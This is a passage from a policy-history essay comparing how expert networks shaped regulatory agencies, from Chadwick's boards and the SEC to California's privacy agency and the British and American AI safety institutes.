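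In February 2026 the joint board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition. Unlike American workplace safety officials, European privacy regulators defend the core of their old rules. This looks like the early Federal Reserve's attachment to its founding doctrine. But they also have a practical argument, because a company that can't identify someone today may be able to after buying another dataset.

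On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a common position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced as a simplification. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition but still want to ease AI training and change the rules on cookies. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticised the compromise for weakening privacy, while the Swedish business confederation, in Svenskt Näringsliv's *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, called it a step in entirely the wrong direction. The governments must still agree on a text with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

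### A ballot measure in California

The founders of California's privacy agency used ballot measures. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, gathered enough signatures in 2018 to put a privacy law on the ballot, then withdrew it when the legislature passed a similar act. Companies soon lobbied to weaken that act, so he sponsored a second measure, which 56 per cent of voters approved in November 2020. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, helped draft the second measure. Mactaggart supplied money and political skill, and Soltani supplied technical knowledge, so together they fit the definition of an expert advocacy network better than either does alone.

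The measure created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which has a five-member board. Soltani became its first executive director in 2021, and Mactaggart later joined the board. When Soltani left in January 2025, the board replaced him with Tom Kemp, who had worked on the 2020 campaign.

The measure also limits later changes. The legislature may amend it by a simple majority, but only in ways that are consistent with and further its purpose of protecting privacy. For example, lawmakers can pass an ordinary bill to let people delete more of their data, but they must ask the voters if they want to abolish the right to delete. This is the kind of protection Terry Moe described, except that it allows changes that further privacy, so the founders' allies can still adapt the law.

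The board itself has much weaker protection. The measure requires members to remain free from external influence "whether direct or indirect", a standard copied from the GDPR. But it leaves out the GDPR's rules on dismissal, which give that standard force. The governor, the attorney general and the leaders of the legislature choose the members and can dismiss them at will.

### The fight over automated decisions

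The 2020 measure required the agency to write rules on people's rights when businesses use "automated decisionmaking technology", but did not define the term. The agency's early drafts defined it to include software that substantially helped a person make a decision. Under those drafts, an employer whose program ranked job applicants would have had to comply even if a manager made the final choice.

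Mactaggart objected that the draft went beyond the statute and burdened businesses too heavily. In November 2024 he cast the only vote against starting the formal process. Business groups also opposed the draft. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* reports that the governor and a group of legislators wrote to the board with their concerns.

In May 2025 the agency cut the draft heavily. The rules now cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The agency also removed all references to artificial intelligence and dropped behavioural advertising from the section on automated decisions, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations After Over a Year in Drafting* (2025). Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms* reports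 that workers lost a proposed right to refuse profiling by AI. Jennifer Urban, who chaired the board, said that it had "cut to the bone". Mactaggart thought the rules had improved.

The board adopted the rules by five votes to none on 24 July 2025. Consumer Watchdog feared that companies would avoid them by having someone approve a computer's decision in name only. The final text partly addresses this by requiring the reviewer to understand the output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the result. But a rejected applicant will find it hard to learn whether the reviewer met these requirements.

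The clause on amendments could not prevent these cuts because it protects only the statute, not the regulations an agency writes under it. The governor did not need to use his power of dismissal. The pressure worked partly because a founder agreed with the critics and could speak with unusual authority about what his measure meant. Soltani had also helped write the measure, and the staff he led wrote the broader drafts. Founders may therefore disagree about their own text when they have to interpret it for a new technology, and a founder on the board may restrain an agency as well as push it too far.

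Much of the package survived. State lawyers approved it in September 2025, after hundreds of public comments and several hearings, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* lists the main duties, including risk assessments before new high-risk uses of personal data, annual security audits for some businesses, and opt-outs or appeals for major automated decisions.

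The agency has also become more active. In September 2025 it fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, then its largest penalty. In January 2026 it opened a website where Californians can ask every registered data broker to delete their information with a single request, and the law required brokers to begin acting on those requests in August. The rules on automated decisions also took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using the technology have until January 2027 to comply. The legislature has used its freedom to strengthen the law, passing a bill in 2025 that will require browsers to offer a signal telling websites not to sell a user's data. Congress could still override all of this with a weaker national law, since a California ballot measure cannot bind it.

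## How much did the networks cause?

When California's privacy agency narrowed its rules on automated decisions, one founder sat on the board and another had led the staff who wrote the broader drafts. The governor and the business groups might have won much the same cuts if neither man had worked there. In the earlier cases too, the founders may have shaped their agencies, or politicians, courts and the passage of time may have produced most of the results.

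### Thirteen cases side by side

In this table, "mixed" means that the evidence points both ways, and "disputed" means that scholars or participants disagree about it.

| Agency | Who drafted its rules | Founders in office | Mandate | Independence | Rigidity | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chadwick's two boards (1834, 1848)** | Chadwick and allies | Chadwick | Mixed | Mixed: nobody to defend them in Parliament | High in doctrine | Low |
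| **Illinois factory inspectorate (1893)** | Kelley, in part | Kelley and two allies | Narrow | Weak | Low; the court was the obstacle | Mixed: employers resisted |
| **Federal Reserve (1913)** | Willis and Glass; Warburg's share disputed | Willis, Warburg | Narrow lending rules | Mixed: officials had freedom they did not use | High; cause disputed | Mixed |
| **SEC (1934)** | Landis, Cohen, Corcoran | Landis | Strong on disclosure only | Mixed | Mixed: slow by 1960 | Good |
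| **Atomic Energy Commission (1946)** | Newman and Miller, with Condon's advice | Scientists, mostly as advisers | Congress added promotion in 1954 | Weak for advisers | Mixed | Lost by 1974 |
| **NHTSA (1966)** | Congress, using Haddon's ideas | Haddon, later Claybrook | Strong on vehicles | Mixed | Disputed | Mixed |
| **Hesse data protection commissioner (1970)** | Simitis, in part | Simitis | Public bodies only until 2011 | Strong | Disputed | Good |
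| **OSHA's exposure limits (1971)** | ACGIH and a standards body | None in charge | Broad, but hard to use | Weak against the courts | High, because of legal procedure | Low |
| **NIH's DNA committee (1974)** | Berg's group and the committee | Curtiss and other scientists | Laboratory safety | Mixed: NIH paid for the research | Low | Mixed; better after 1978 |
| **HFEA (1991)** | Warnock's committee, including McLaren | McLaren, in a minority | Clear, now dated | Mixed | Disputed | High |
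| **European Central Bank (1998)** | Central bank governors | Duisenberg, Padoa-Schioppa | Stable prices first | Very strong | Mixed: fixed treaty, flexible practice | Disputed |
| **CFPB (2011)** | Warren had the idea; Congress chose the structure | Warren and allies | Broad, with exemptions | Strong on paper, weak under opponents | Too early to tell | Split by party |
| **California privacy agency (2020)** | Mactaggart, Soltani | Both | Broad in law, narrower in the rules | Weak | Low | Mixed |

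Few of these founders got the mandate they wanted. The central bankers came closest, because governments put most of their draft straight into a treaty.

There is no clear link between how rigid the rules became and whether the founders held office. The hygienists whose limits have barely changed since 1971 never ran OSHA, while the biologists on NIH's committee began loosening their own rules within three years.

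The thirteen cases were included only because the pattern was easy to see in them, so they cannot show how common any of these results are. A fair sample would also include networks that campaigned and got nothing, and agencies that began without a network. If legislatures weaken the mandate of every new agency, as they may, we could not learn anything about founders in particular from the cuts in the table. Each entry also reduces years or decades to a few words, and another reader could reasonably fill in some of them differently.

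### Marine scientists in government

A better test compares governments that face the same policy but give experts different amounts of influence. Haas (1989), in *Do regimes matter?*, did this with the Mediterranean Action Plan, a joint effort against pollution that Mediterranean countries adopted in 1975 under the United Nations Environment Programme. Ecologists and marine scientists had strong influence in some of these governments and very little in others. Haas asked whether the governments where they had more influence did more to carry out the plan.

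He found that they did. The plan gave scientists research money, equipment and contacts abroad, and some of them gained posts or influence in their governments. Egypt, Greece and Israel were among the countries where these scientists became well established and policy changed most. Algeria's leaders had at first regarded environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, but they came to support pollution controls after specialists gained influence in the administration.

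The comparison doesn't show whether hiring marine scientists led governments to support pollution controls or the reverse, since a government that already wants cleaner water has a reason to hire them. Algeria's change of mind is evidence against this second explanation, but its leaders may also have been responding to worsening pollution on their own coast. The comparison also covers few countries, and they differed in wealth, industry and dependence on tourism. European law was another influence. Kütting notes in *The new concept of effectiveness* that the plan's 1980 protocol on pollution from land took its list of substances partly from European Community legislation. Greece joined the Community the following year, so it would have faced some of the same demands even if its ministries had employed no scientists.

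Kütting mainly objects that researchers treated cooperation as success. The 1980 protocol set no emission limits and no deadlines. Oil was the planners' main concern in the 1970s, but the earlier protocols, which covered dumping and emergencies at sea, did not cover the oil that tankers routinely released while loading and unloading. Her criticism does not contradict Haas's finding about government policy, but scientists in office may have been getting their governments to comply with an agreement too weak to clean the sea.

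### Two panels on hormones in beef

Dunlop used two standards to judge the two groups of scientists who advised the European Commission on beef hormones. Advice is *efficient* if it helps the politicians who requested it get the policy they want. It adds *credibility* if it convinces other people that the policy will last.

In the early 1980s the Commission's agriculture department wanted to ban five growth hormones, but three member states, the United States and Canada objected. In 1982 it asked for a review by established specialists under Eric Lamming, a British professor. They chose their own question and timetable. In 1983 they reported that the three natural hormones posed no additional risk if farmers used them properly. They did not study misuse, which had caused the scare that led to the review. The Commission pressed ahead with a ban, cancelled the panel's closing meeting and never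 published its final report, which had found all five hormones safe. In 1987 the scientists broke their confidentiality agreements and presented the report at a veterinary conference.

The ban led to a trade dispute, which the European Union lost at the World Trade Organization. In January 1998 the organisation's appeal body gave the EU fifteen months to produce a proper risk assessment. This time the Commission's consumer protection department recruited the scientists itself. It picked people from several disciplines who knew little of one another's work, and it set the question and the deadline. In 1999 the scientists concluded that all six hormones under review posed unacceptable risks, partly because of misuse and poor controls on exports.

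The supervised panel delivered both efficiency and credibility, unlike Lamming's panel, which delivered neither. The European Parliament, most member states and consumer groups already favoured a ban, and the supervised panel shared their caution. But advice that is efficient in Dunlop's sense can still be wrong. International scientific opinion still agreed with Lamming in 1999, and the officials had learned to recruit experts who would approach the question the way they did.

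Dunlop warns against generalising from a dispute in which politicians and the public already had strong views. She suggests that experts' independence may be enough to win trust when fewer people care about an issue. The comparison is also flawed because the second panel worked after the mad cow disease scandal, when European consumers had become much more anxious about beef.

### Do the experts need to agree?

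Cross (2013) proposes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that more cohesive groups of experts have more influence. She suggests judging cohesion by how members are selected and trained, how often and how well they meet, their professional norms, and their common culture. Her example of a strong common culture is the EU's senior military officials. When their governments order them to oppose an existing consensus, they often skip the meeting and send deputies to read out the instructions.

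Cross presents this as a hypothesis for others to test, and the panels Dunlop describes count against it. All 22 members of Lamming's highly cohesive group endorsed its conclusions, yet the Commission ignored them and adopted the advice of a panel whose members barely knew each other. Cross could reply that the Commission wanted a ban before either panel met, and she does allow for such political conditions. But if so, the officials' choice of experts mattered more than the experts' cohesion.

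*The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) examines the American nuclear arms control experts whose ideas led to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They were split into several factions but had enough common ground to oppose their intellectual and political rivals. Similarly, Willis and Warburg, two of the Federal Reserve's founders, argued for years over who deserved credit for the Federal Reserve Act but broadly shared the real-bills doctrine. A network can apparently survive many quarrels if its members agree on what causes the problem and what to do about it.

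Cohesion probably has a drawback too, because experts who avoid contradicting one another in meetings may take longer to notice that a shared belief is wrong.

### Two agencies without a founding network

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened in December 1970 to enforce laws that campaigners had demanded, but few of its first staff had campaigned for them. *The Guardian* (Williams, 1993) describes how Ralph Nader and others pressed Senator Edmund Muskie to improve his weak clean-air law of 1967. Muskie, who hoped to be president, then led the fight for the much tougher Clean Air Act of 1970. President Nixon created the agency partly to deny Muskie the issue. He formed it by merging 15 existing programmes, which had 5,800 employees in total (EPA, 1990).

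In *The Internal Structure of EPA Rulemaking*, McGarity (1991) disputes some political scientists' description of the agency's first employees as environmental zealots. He writes that some new recruits fitted the description but most of the staff who came from older departments did not, and that many managers used the transfers to get rid of people they did not want.

The case of DDT shows how much the origins of the EPA's staff mattered. The officials who registered pesticides came from the Department of Agriculture, where they had defended DDT. They defended it again to the EPA's first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, and in early 1971 he declined to suspend it. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had begun as a group of concerned scientists, kept up the pressure from outside. After hearings and two expert reviews, Ruckelshaus banned DDT in June 1972. A staff of campaigners would probably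 have advised a ban at once, so the inherited staff may have delayed it by about fifteen months, but they did not prevent it.

The EPA also misjudged the public, though founders did not contribute to the mistake. Its clean-air plan for Los Angeles included a surcharge that would have reached $450 a year on each of more than 90,000 downtown parking spaces. Business leaders and unions protested, and the agency backed down. The episode resembled the revolt against the ignition interlock.

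The contrast with the founding networks is imperfect because several insiders who helped design the agency later worked there. Douglas Costle was on the staff of the council that recommended the agency, and he later led the agency under President Carter. Russell Train, the leading witness for the plan in Congress, succeeded Ruckelshaus in 1973. The EPA Alumni Association's *Behind the Scenes at the Creation of EPA* places John Quarles, later the agency's enforcement chief, on the White House committee that prepared Nixon's environmental message. Like Landis, these men went from helping design an agency to working in it, but they started inside the government.

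The Interstate Commerce Commission is a contrasting case on the question of rigidity. Congress created it in 1887 to regulate the railways, after years of protest by farmers and other shippers. It employed able experts, including the economist Henry Carter Adams, who ran its statistical work from 1888. But no network drafted its law and then took over its leadership.

The Interstate Commerce Commission nevertheless grew rigid. Weingast discusses George Stigler's finding that in the 1920s and 1930s the commission protected the carriers it regulated from competition by trucks. In 1961 the Southern Railway bought large new hopper cars and tried to cut its grain rates by more than half. Competing carriers objected, and the railway did not get final approval for the lower rates until 1965. Congress abolished the commission in 1995.

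### Three rival explanations

If *politicians choose the experts who suit them*, then experts should lose influence when they displease their sponsors or when their sponsors leave office. Lamming's panel fits this prediction. So do Kelley, whom a new governor dismissed, and Oppenheimer's committee, whose advice against the hydrogen bomb President Truman rejected. Even Adler's arms-control experts owed part of their success to being selected by the US government. It chose their ideas as its basis for negotiating with the Soviet Union, and Cross notes that it had initially selected the experts too.

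Spiros Simitis fits this pattern less well, because the law protected him from dismissal and he outlasted a change of government in Hesse. Politicians' preferences therefore seem to matter most when they make appointments, and less afterwards if experts have strong formal independence. It is very hard to tell whether politicians already held the views that guided their appointments or were persuaded of them by the network. Roosevelt, for example, may have appointed Landis because he already favoured disclosure, or because Frankfurter's circle had convinced him of it.

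If *legislative bargaining sets an agency's structure*, the structure should depend on what it takes to pass the bill, even when the agency's founders propose something else. The Senate made the SEC a separate commission, which its drafters had not sought, and Congress gave Warren's bureau a single director instead of the board Obama had proposed. Agencies without founders should show the same kind of bargaining, and the EPA does. EPA's *The Guardian* (1992) says that Congressman John Dingell proposed a larger cabinet department that would also have taken over other departments' water and sewer programmes. But committees in both houses approved Nixon's narrower plan.

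Bargaining explains less about what officials do once they have a statute. Congress never told NHTSA to prefer airbags to seat belts. That preference came from Haddon's theory, and the agency pursued airbags for years.

In 1955, the political scientist Marver Bernstein proposed that all regulatory commissions age. In his account, an agency begins in a long campaign for reform, fights the industry vigorously in its youth, becomes cautious in maturity as the public loses interest, and mainly protects the industry in old age. If he was right, agencies should become more rigid with age whether or not they had a founding network.

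The Interstate Commerce Commission fits Bernstein's life cycle well, but other agencies do not. OSHA's limits were hard to change almost from the start, and the HFEA was more than thirty years old when it asked for a longer limit on embryo research. Weingast's main objection is that Bernstein's cycle runs in only one direction, while some agencies recover. In Weingast's model, an agency can return to serving the public when voters start to care about its subject again.

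Weingast used agency budgets to test the rival models on five areas of regulation. He reasoned that protecting an unorganised public costs an agency more than helping an organised industry, so the amount of money Congress provides should indicate which it intends. His model fitted four areas better than the life-cycle model did, and none of the models fitted the Food and Drug Administration. He called the results preliminary. A budget can also grow for reasons unrelated to whom the agency serves.

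The thirteen cases only partly separate these explanations. Bargaining explains agencies' mandates and formal independence better than the founders' influence does, because legislatures altered so many of the founders' plans. Legal procedure explains rigidity better than either the founders or an agency's age in the two clearest cases, OSHA's limits and NIH's guidelines. The Federal Reserve is the main exception, since its officials could have acted but mostly did not.

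The founders' influence is easiest to see in what an agency's staff believed and which harms they looked for. The best evidence that such beliefs matter is that Mississippi's banks fared differently under two Reserve Banks, but this does not show where the officials got their beliefs.

A stronger test would start with all the agencies created in a given period. David Lewis's list of 423 American agencies would be a good base, if someone recorded who drafted each agency's rules and where its first leaders came from. Researchers could then compare agencies that had a founding network with those that didn't, matching them on legal structure and political support.

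## Who founded and staffed the AI safety institutes?

In most of the earlier cases, scholars studied the founders long after they had left office. Researchers began to study the AI safety network in 2022, a year before the British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes. The careers of the people who joined the institutes are also recent and easy to check. The network supplied several of the institutes' first technical leaders, as the earlier networks did for their agencies. Unlike those networks, it did not draft rules, because the institutes had none to enforce.

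### Careers advice, forums, forecasts and prizes

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, argued that several overlapping groups had merged into one epistemic community. Its members included effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers; longtermists, who give great weight to people not yet born; and researchers on risks of human extinction. The study started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for AI safety work until his exchange collapsed in November 2022.

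The study describes four activities that sustain this community. Careers advice and web forums bring in recruits. A computer science student might read *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, ask the charity 80,000 Hours which jobs would reduce the danger, and join the discussion on the forum LessWrong. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on events such as the arrival of human-level AI, which donors can act on. Researchers post much of their work online without peer review, and others quickly build on it. Prizes encourage outsiders to work on the community's questions. In September 2022, for example, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could greatly change its estimates of the risk from AI, but FTX collapsed before the fund could award the prize.

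*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, based on observing forums, forecasting platforms and competitions. This method can show how a group recruits and persuades, but not how many people belong to it or whether a particular minister listened to it. Starting from one donor's grants may also have made the community look more united than it was. Ahmed also had her own point of view, having worked at the AI Now Institute, which concentrates on harms that AI already causes. In *Episode 101* of the podcast Overthink, she spoke of institutions that "so quickly fell for this hype".

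People in AI safety disagree more than the word "community" suggests. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts in the field. Many thought the main threat was an AI that pursues the wrong goals and takes over, but there was more opposition to such standard views than the interviewer expected. Seventeen people are too few to measure how divided the field is, and Adler's arms control experts had influence even though they were split into factions.

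The AI safety field gets its money from fewer sources than its ideas. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that one foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. The foundation is also Transformer's main funder, which if anything makes the outlet's criticism of the field more persuasive.

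### Safety and ethics

The harms that founders from AI safety are most likely to overlook are those studied in the neighbouring field of AI ethics, such as biased hiring software and face recognition that leads police to the wrong person.

Roytburg and Miller measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. About 45 per cent of these matched only safety keywords, 46 per cent only ethics keywords, and the rest both. They then mapped co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper, and report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. On average, 16.9 per cent of safety researchers could reach a given ethics researcher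 through a chain of at most five co-author links, compared with 21.5 per cent if the safety and ethics labels had been assigned at random.

The divide is real but narrower than the first figure suggests, since 51 per cent of the authors on the map had worked on both subjects by the same classification. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields, and conclude that contact depends on a few individuals. But the share was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels, so most of this concentration comes from how co-authorship works in general. Their data leave out preprints and forum posts, where much AI safety research first appears.

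*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,550 titles and abstracts from conferences, safety laboratories and non-profits. It found that ethics researchers concentrate on injustice and present harms, and safety researchers on anticipating what more capable systems might do. Both groups worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. An institute that hired only from the safety side would therefore share some of the ethics field's concerns, but probably not its focus on the people AI harms now.

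### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million in funding. At first it was meant as much to help Britain build and use AI as to make AI safe. By 18 June, when the government named Ian Hogarth as chair, safety research had become a key focus. Hogarth had founded the concert website Songkick and a venture capital fund. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. He had written a newspaper article that spring urging companies to slow down, but that does not show he belonged to an advocacy network, and his career had been in business.

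But some of the recruiting did happen through the network. Someone with no link to the taskforce shared Hogarth's appeal for staff on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*. In October Hogarth thanked an "emerging international network" of supporters, some of whom had been telling their contacts to join.

When Hogarth arrived, the department had one researcher with experience of the most advanced models, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to work there. By September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as it was now called, had hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Hogarth measured progress by the team's combined years of experience in advanced AI, which rose from 3 in June to 50 in September and 150 by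 the end of October. This was a sensible way to track a shortage of skills, but it left out expertise in anything else.

The Frontier AI Taskforce drew on safety researchers and on people from other fields. Its advisory board included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, as well as the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and a family doctor. In its second report, the taskforce announced that Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics, would help it test for social harms.

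On 2 November 2023, at the end of a summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute overview* (2023) gave its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Markson (2023) reports in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the department remained responsible for finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capabilities. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, the new institute therefore had no formal duty to promote the technology it examined, though it answered to ministers who still had that duty.

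### The first leaders

| Person | Early post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| **Ian Hogarth** | Chair, UK | Technology founder and investor |
| **Ollie Ilott** | Director, UK | Civil servant in the prime minister's office |
| **Jade Leung** | Chief technology officer, UK | GovAI, then OpenAI |
| **Geoffrey Irving** | Research director, UK | OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| **Chris Summerfield** | Research director, UK | Oxford University and Google DeepMind |
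| **Yarin Gal** | Research director, UK | Oxford University |
| **Elizabeth Kelly** | Director, US | White House economic adviser |
| **Elham Tabassi** | Chief technology officer, US | Government measurement scientist |
| **Paul Christiano** | Head of AI safety, US | OpenAI, then the Alignment Research Center |

Government insiders ran both institutes day to day, while most technical leaders came from AI companies, universities and non-profits. By May 2024 the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024).

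Leung's career comes closest to the older pattern. She helped found GovAI, a research group on AI policy, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. She then led OpenAI's governance team. In October 2023 she took a large pay cut to join the taskforce. She said in TIME's *Jade Leung* that decisions about AI needed "a public interest body that is genuinely representing people". She later also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she stepped back from both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with a leading role in establishing it.

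Jade Leung had also co-written *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a May 2023 paper listed on her GovAI page. It proposed testing models for dangerous capabilities and giving outside evaluators access to them. Bengio and Christiano were among her co-authors, and within a year all three had taken posts in, or advised, institutes that did such testing. The paper appeared between the taskforce's announcement in April and its turn towards safety in June, but the timing does not show that ministers acted on it, because company leaders and well-known scientists were issuing public warnings in the same weeks.

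### The dispute over Paul Christiano

The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency known for careful measurement. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Christiano. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism would damage the institute's objectivity. VentureBeat also reported that the hiring process was rushed and that the appointment came directly from the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

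VentureBeat attributed the reported threat to resign over the appointment to "at least two sources", whom it did not name. It did not say whether the sources worked at NIST or how many people had made the threat. No resignations over the appointment became public. Some scientists were quite plausibly unhappy, but the evidence is too weak to show that staff revolted.

NIST had built its reputation on things it could measure, but its new AI safety institute would have to test for dangers that had not yet occurred. In December 2023 members of Congress from both parties had already criticised NIST for failing to announce a competition for the institute's research grants, one of which might go to RAND, a think tank with links to effective altruism.

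Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for work President Biden's executive order had assigned to the institute, such as assessing whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Christiano was not a weapons expert, so his experience testing models is a better argument for appointing him. He had run OpenAI's team on aligning language models, then founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation project tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. Few people had done this work. Kaushik also sympathised with NIST's scientists, and thought Raimondo should reconsider if the best of them would leave over the appointment.

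Raimondo announced the appointment in April, and Christiano gave up his seat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. He had earlier faced a similar conflict of interest in Britain, where he sat on the taskforce's advisory board while the taskforce was working with his own centre's evaluation project. Because the field is so small, people who know how to test AI models have usually worked for or with the companies that make them.

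### Where the network drafted law

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, came closest to giving the network its own agency. One of the bill's three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had sent staff to the British taskforce. In California, sponsors often help write a bill as well as campaign for it. The early text created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department, which would have reviewed developers' safety certificates and charged them fees. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the division, which they did in August, leaving a nine-member board with a smaller role. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so the people who helped draft it could not go on to enforce it.

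Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, had written about James Landis's faith in expert agencies. The law that followed in 2025, SB 53, created no new regulator. Companies report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, and the attorney general enforces the law.

New York's RAISE Act had weaker links to the network. Its sponsors were Alex Bores, a computer scientist who had worked at Palantir, and Andrew Gounardes, a lawyer. Bengio supported it, as did Encode, a youth-led group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 left enforcement to the attorney general. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and added an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. As with the SEC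 and Warren's bureau, political bargaining determined the office's structure. Bores ran for Congress rather than working there.

In Europe, people from the network helped write a code of practice for an office that can punish companies. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the makers of general-purpose AI models, and the voluntary code explains how to meet them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, chose thirteen independent experts to chair the drafting. Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, with Rajkumar as one of his deputies. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a deputy in the group on how companies manage risk internally. Leaders from outside the network included a copyright professor and a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly a thousand companies, campaigners and academics took part, and the final text appeared in July 2025.

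A company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the underlying duties. But the chairs did not go on to run the office, whose first head, Lucilla Sioli, was already a Commission official. Rajkumar worked in government first and drafted rules afterwards, the opposite order to Landis. Bengio advised one institute and drafted rules for another body, but did not join the staff of either.

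### Staff before statutes

Florence Kelley and most of the other founders had a statute before they had inspectors, whereas the AI safety institutes hired their experts first. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the British and American institutes with Japan's, which opened in February 2024. All three were technical government bodies focused on the safety of advanced AI, and none had regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office does similar testing but also regulates.

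The closest precedent is the NIH committee on recombinant DNA, but NIH controlled the laboratories' research funding. The institutes had no comparable power over AI companies. The British taskforce could examine unreleased models only because several companies had promised it access in June 2023.

The institutes had no rules to write or enforce, so their founders had influence mainly through their choice of tests. The tests the British institute published in April 2024 covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, the strength of models' safeguards, and models' ability to act on their own. They did not cover bias or fairness, although the taskforce had demonstrated societal harms at Bletchley and brought in Chowdhury. Araujo and colleagues report the complaint that the first institutes may neglect such subjects. The selection fits what safety researchers had been studying, but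 also what intelligence agencies worry about, and both groups had seats on the advisory board.

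## How have the institutes' mandates and independence changed?

The British and American institutes both began without a statute, so their governments could rename, redirect or close them without a legislative vote, and they could examine a model only if its developer agreed. Three years later, the British institute has a larger role in government, but in 2026 a foreign government interrupted its work for 17 days. The American institute has been renamed twice, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its findings. The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the bodies that test advanced models, but it gained them only in August 2026.

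### Three names in Washington

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February.

That month Axios reported that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees. Many of the institute's staff were probationary because it was barely a year old. NIST dismissed far fewer people in March, and it is unclear how many of them worked at the institute.

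The mandate changed next. In March 2025 Wired reported that the institute's outside research partners had received new instructions, which no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness, to reduce "ideological bias" in models. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He announced that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to limit anyone.

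After the change of government, Lutnick told CAISI to be the industry's main contact in government, to assess foreign AI systems and to resist burdensome regulation abroad. He also kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, which both safety researchers and security officials cared about. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the renaming as a shift from safety towards standards and innovation, which captures the centre's stated purpose but describes its tests less accurately.

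### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, as the centre's director and dismissed him within days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, confirms the quick dismissal but not the reason. If the reports are right, the administration will find it hard to recruit a director, since most people qualified for the job have similar ties. Paul Christiano had earlier been appointed despite critics' objections to his links with effective altruism.

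Chris Fall replaced Burns but resigned after about three months, and officials confirmed his departure on 20 July. The head of NIST has been acting director since. Stanciuc notes that by the time Fall left, Trump had signed an order asking developers to submit new models for voluntary review.

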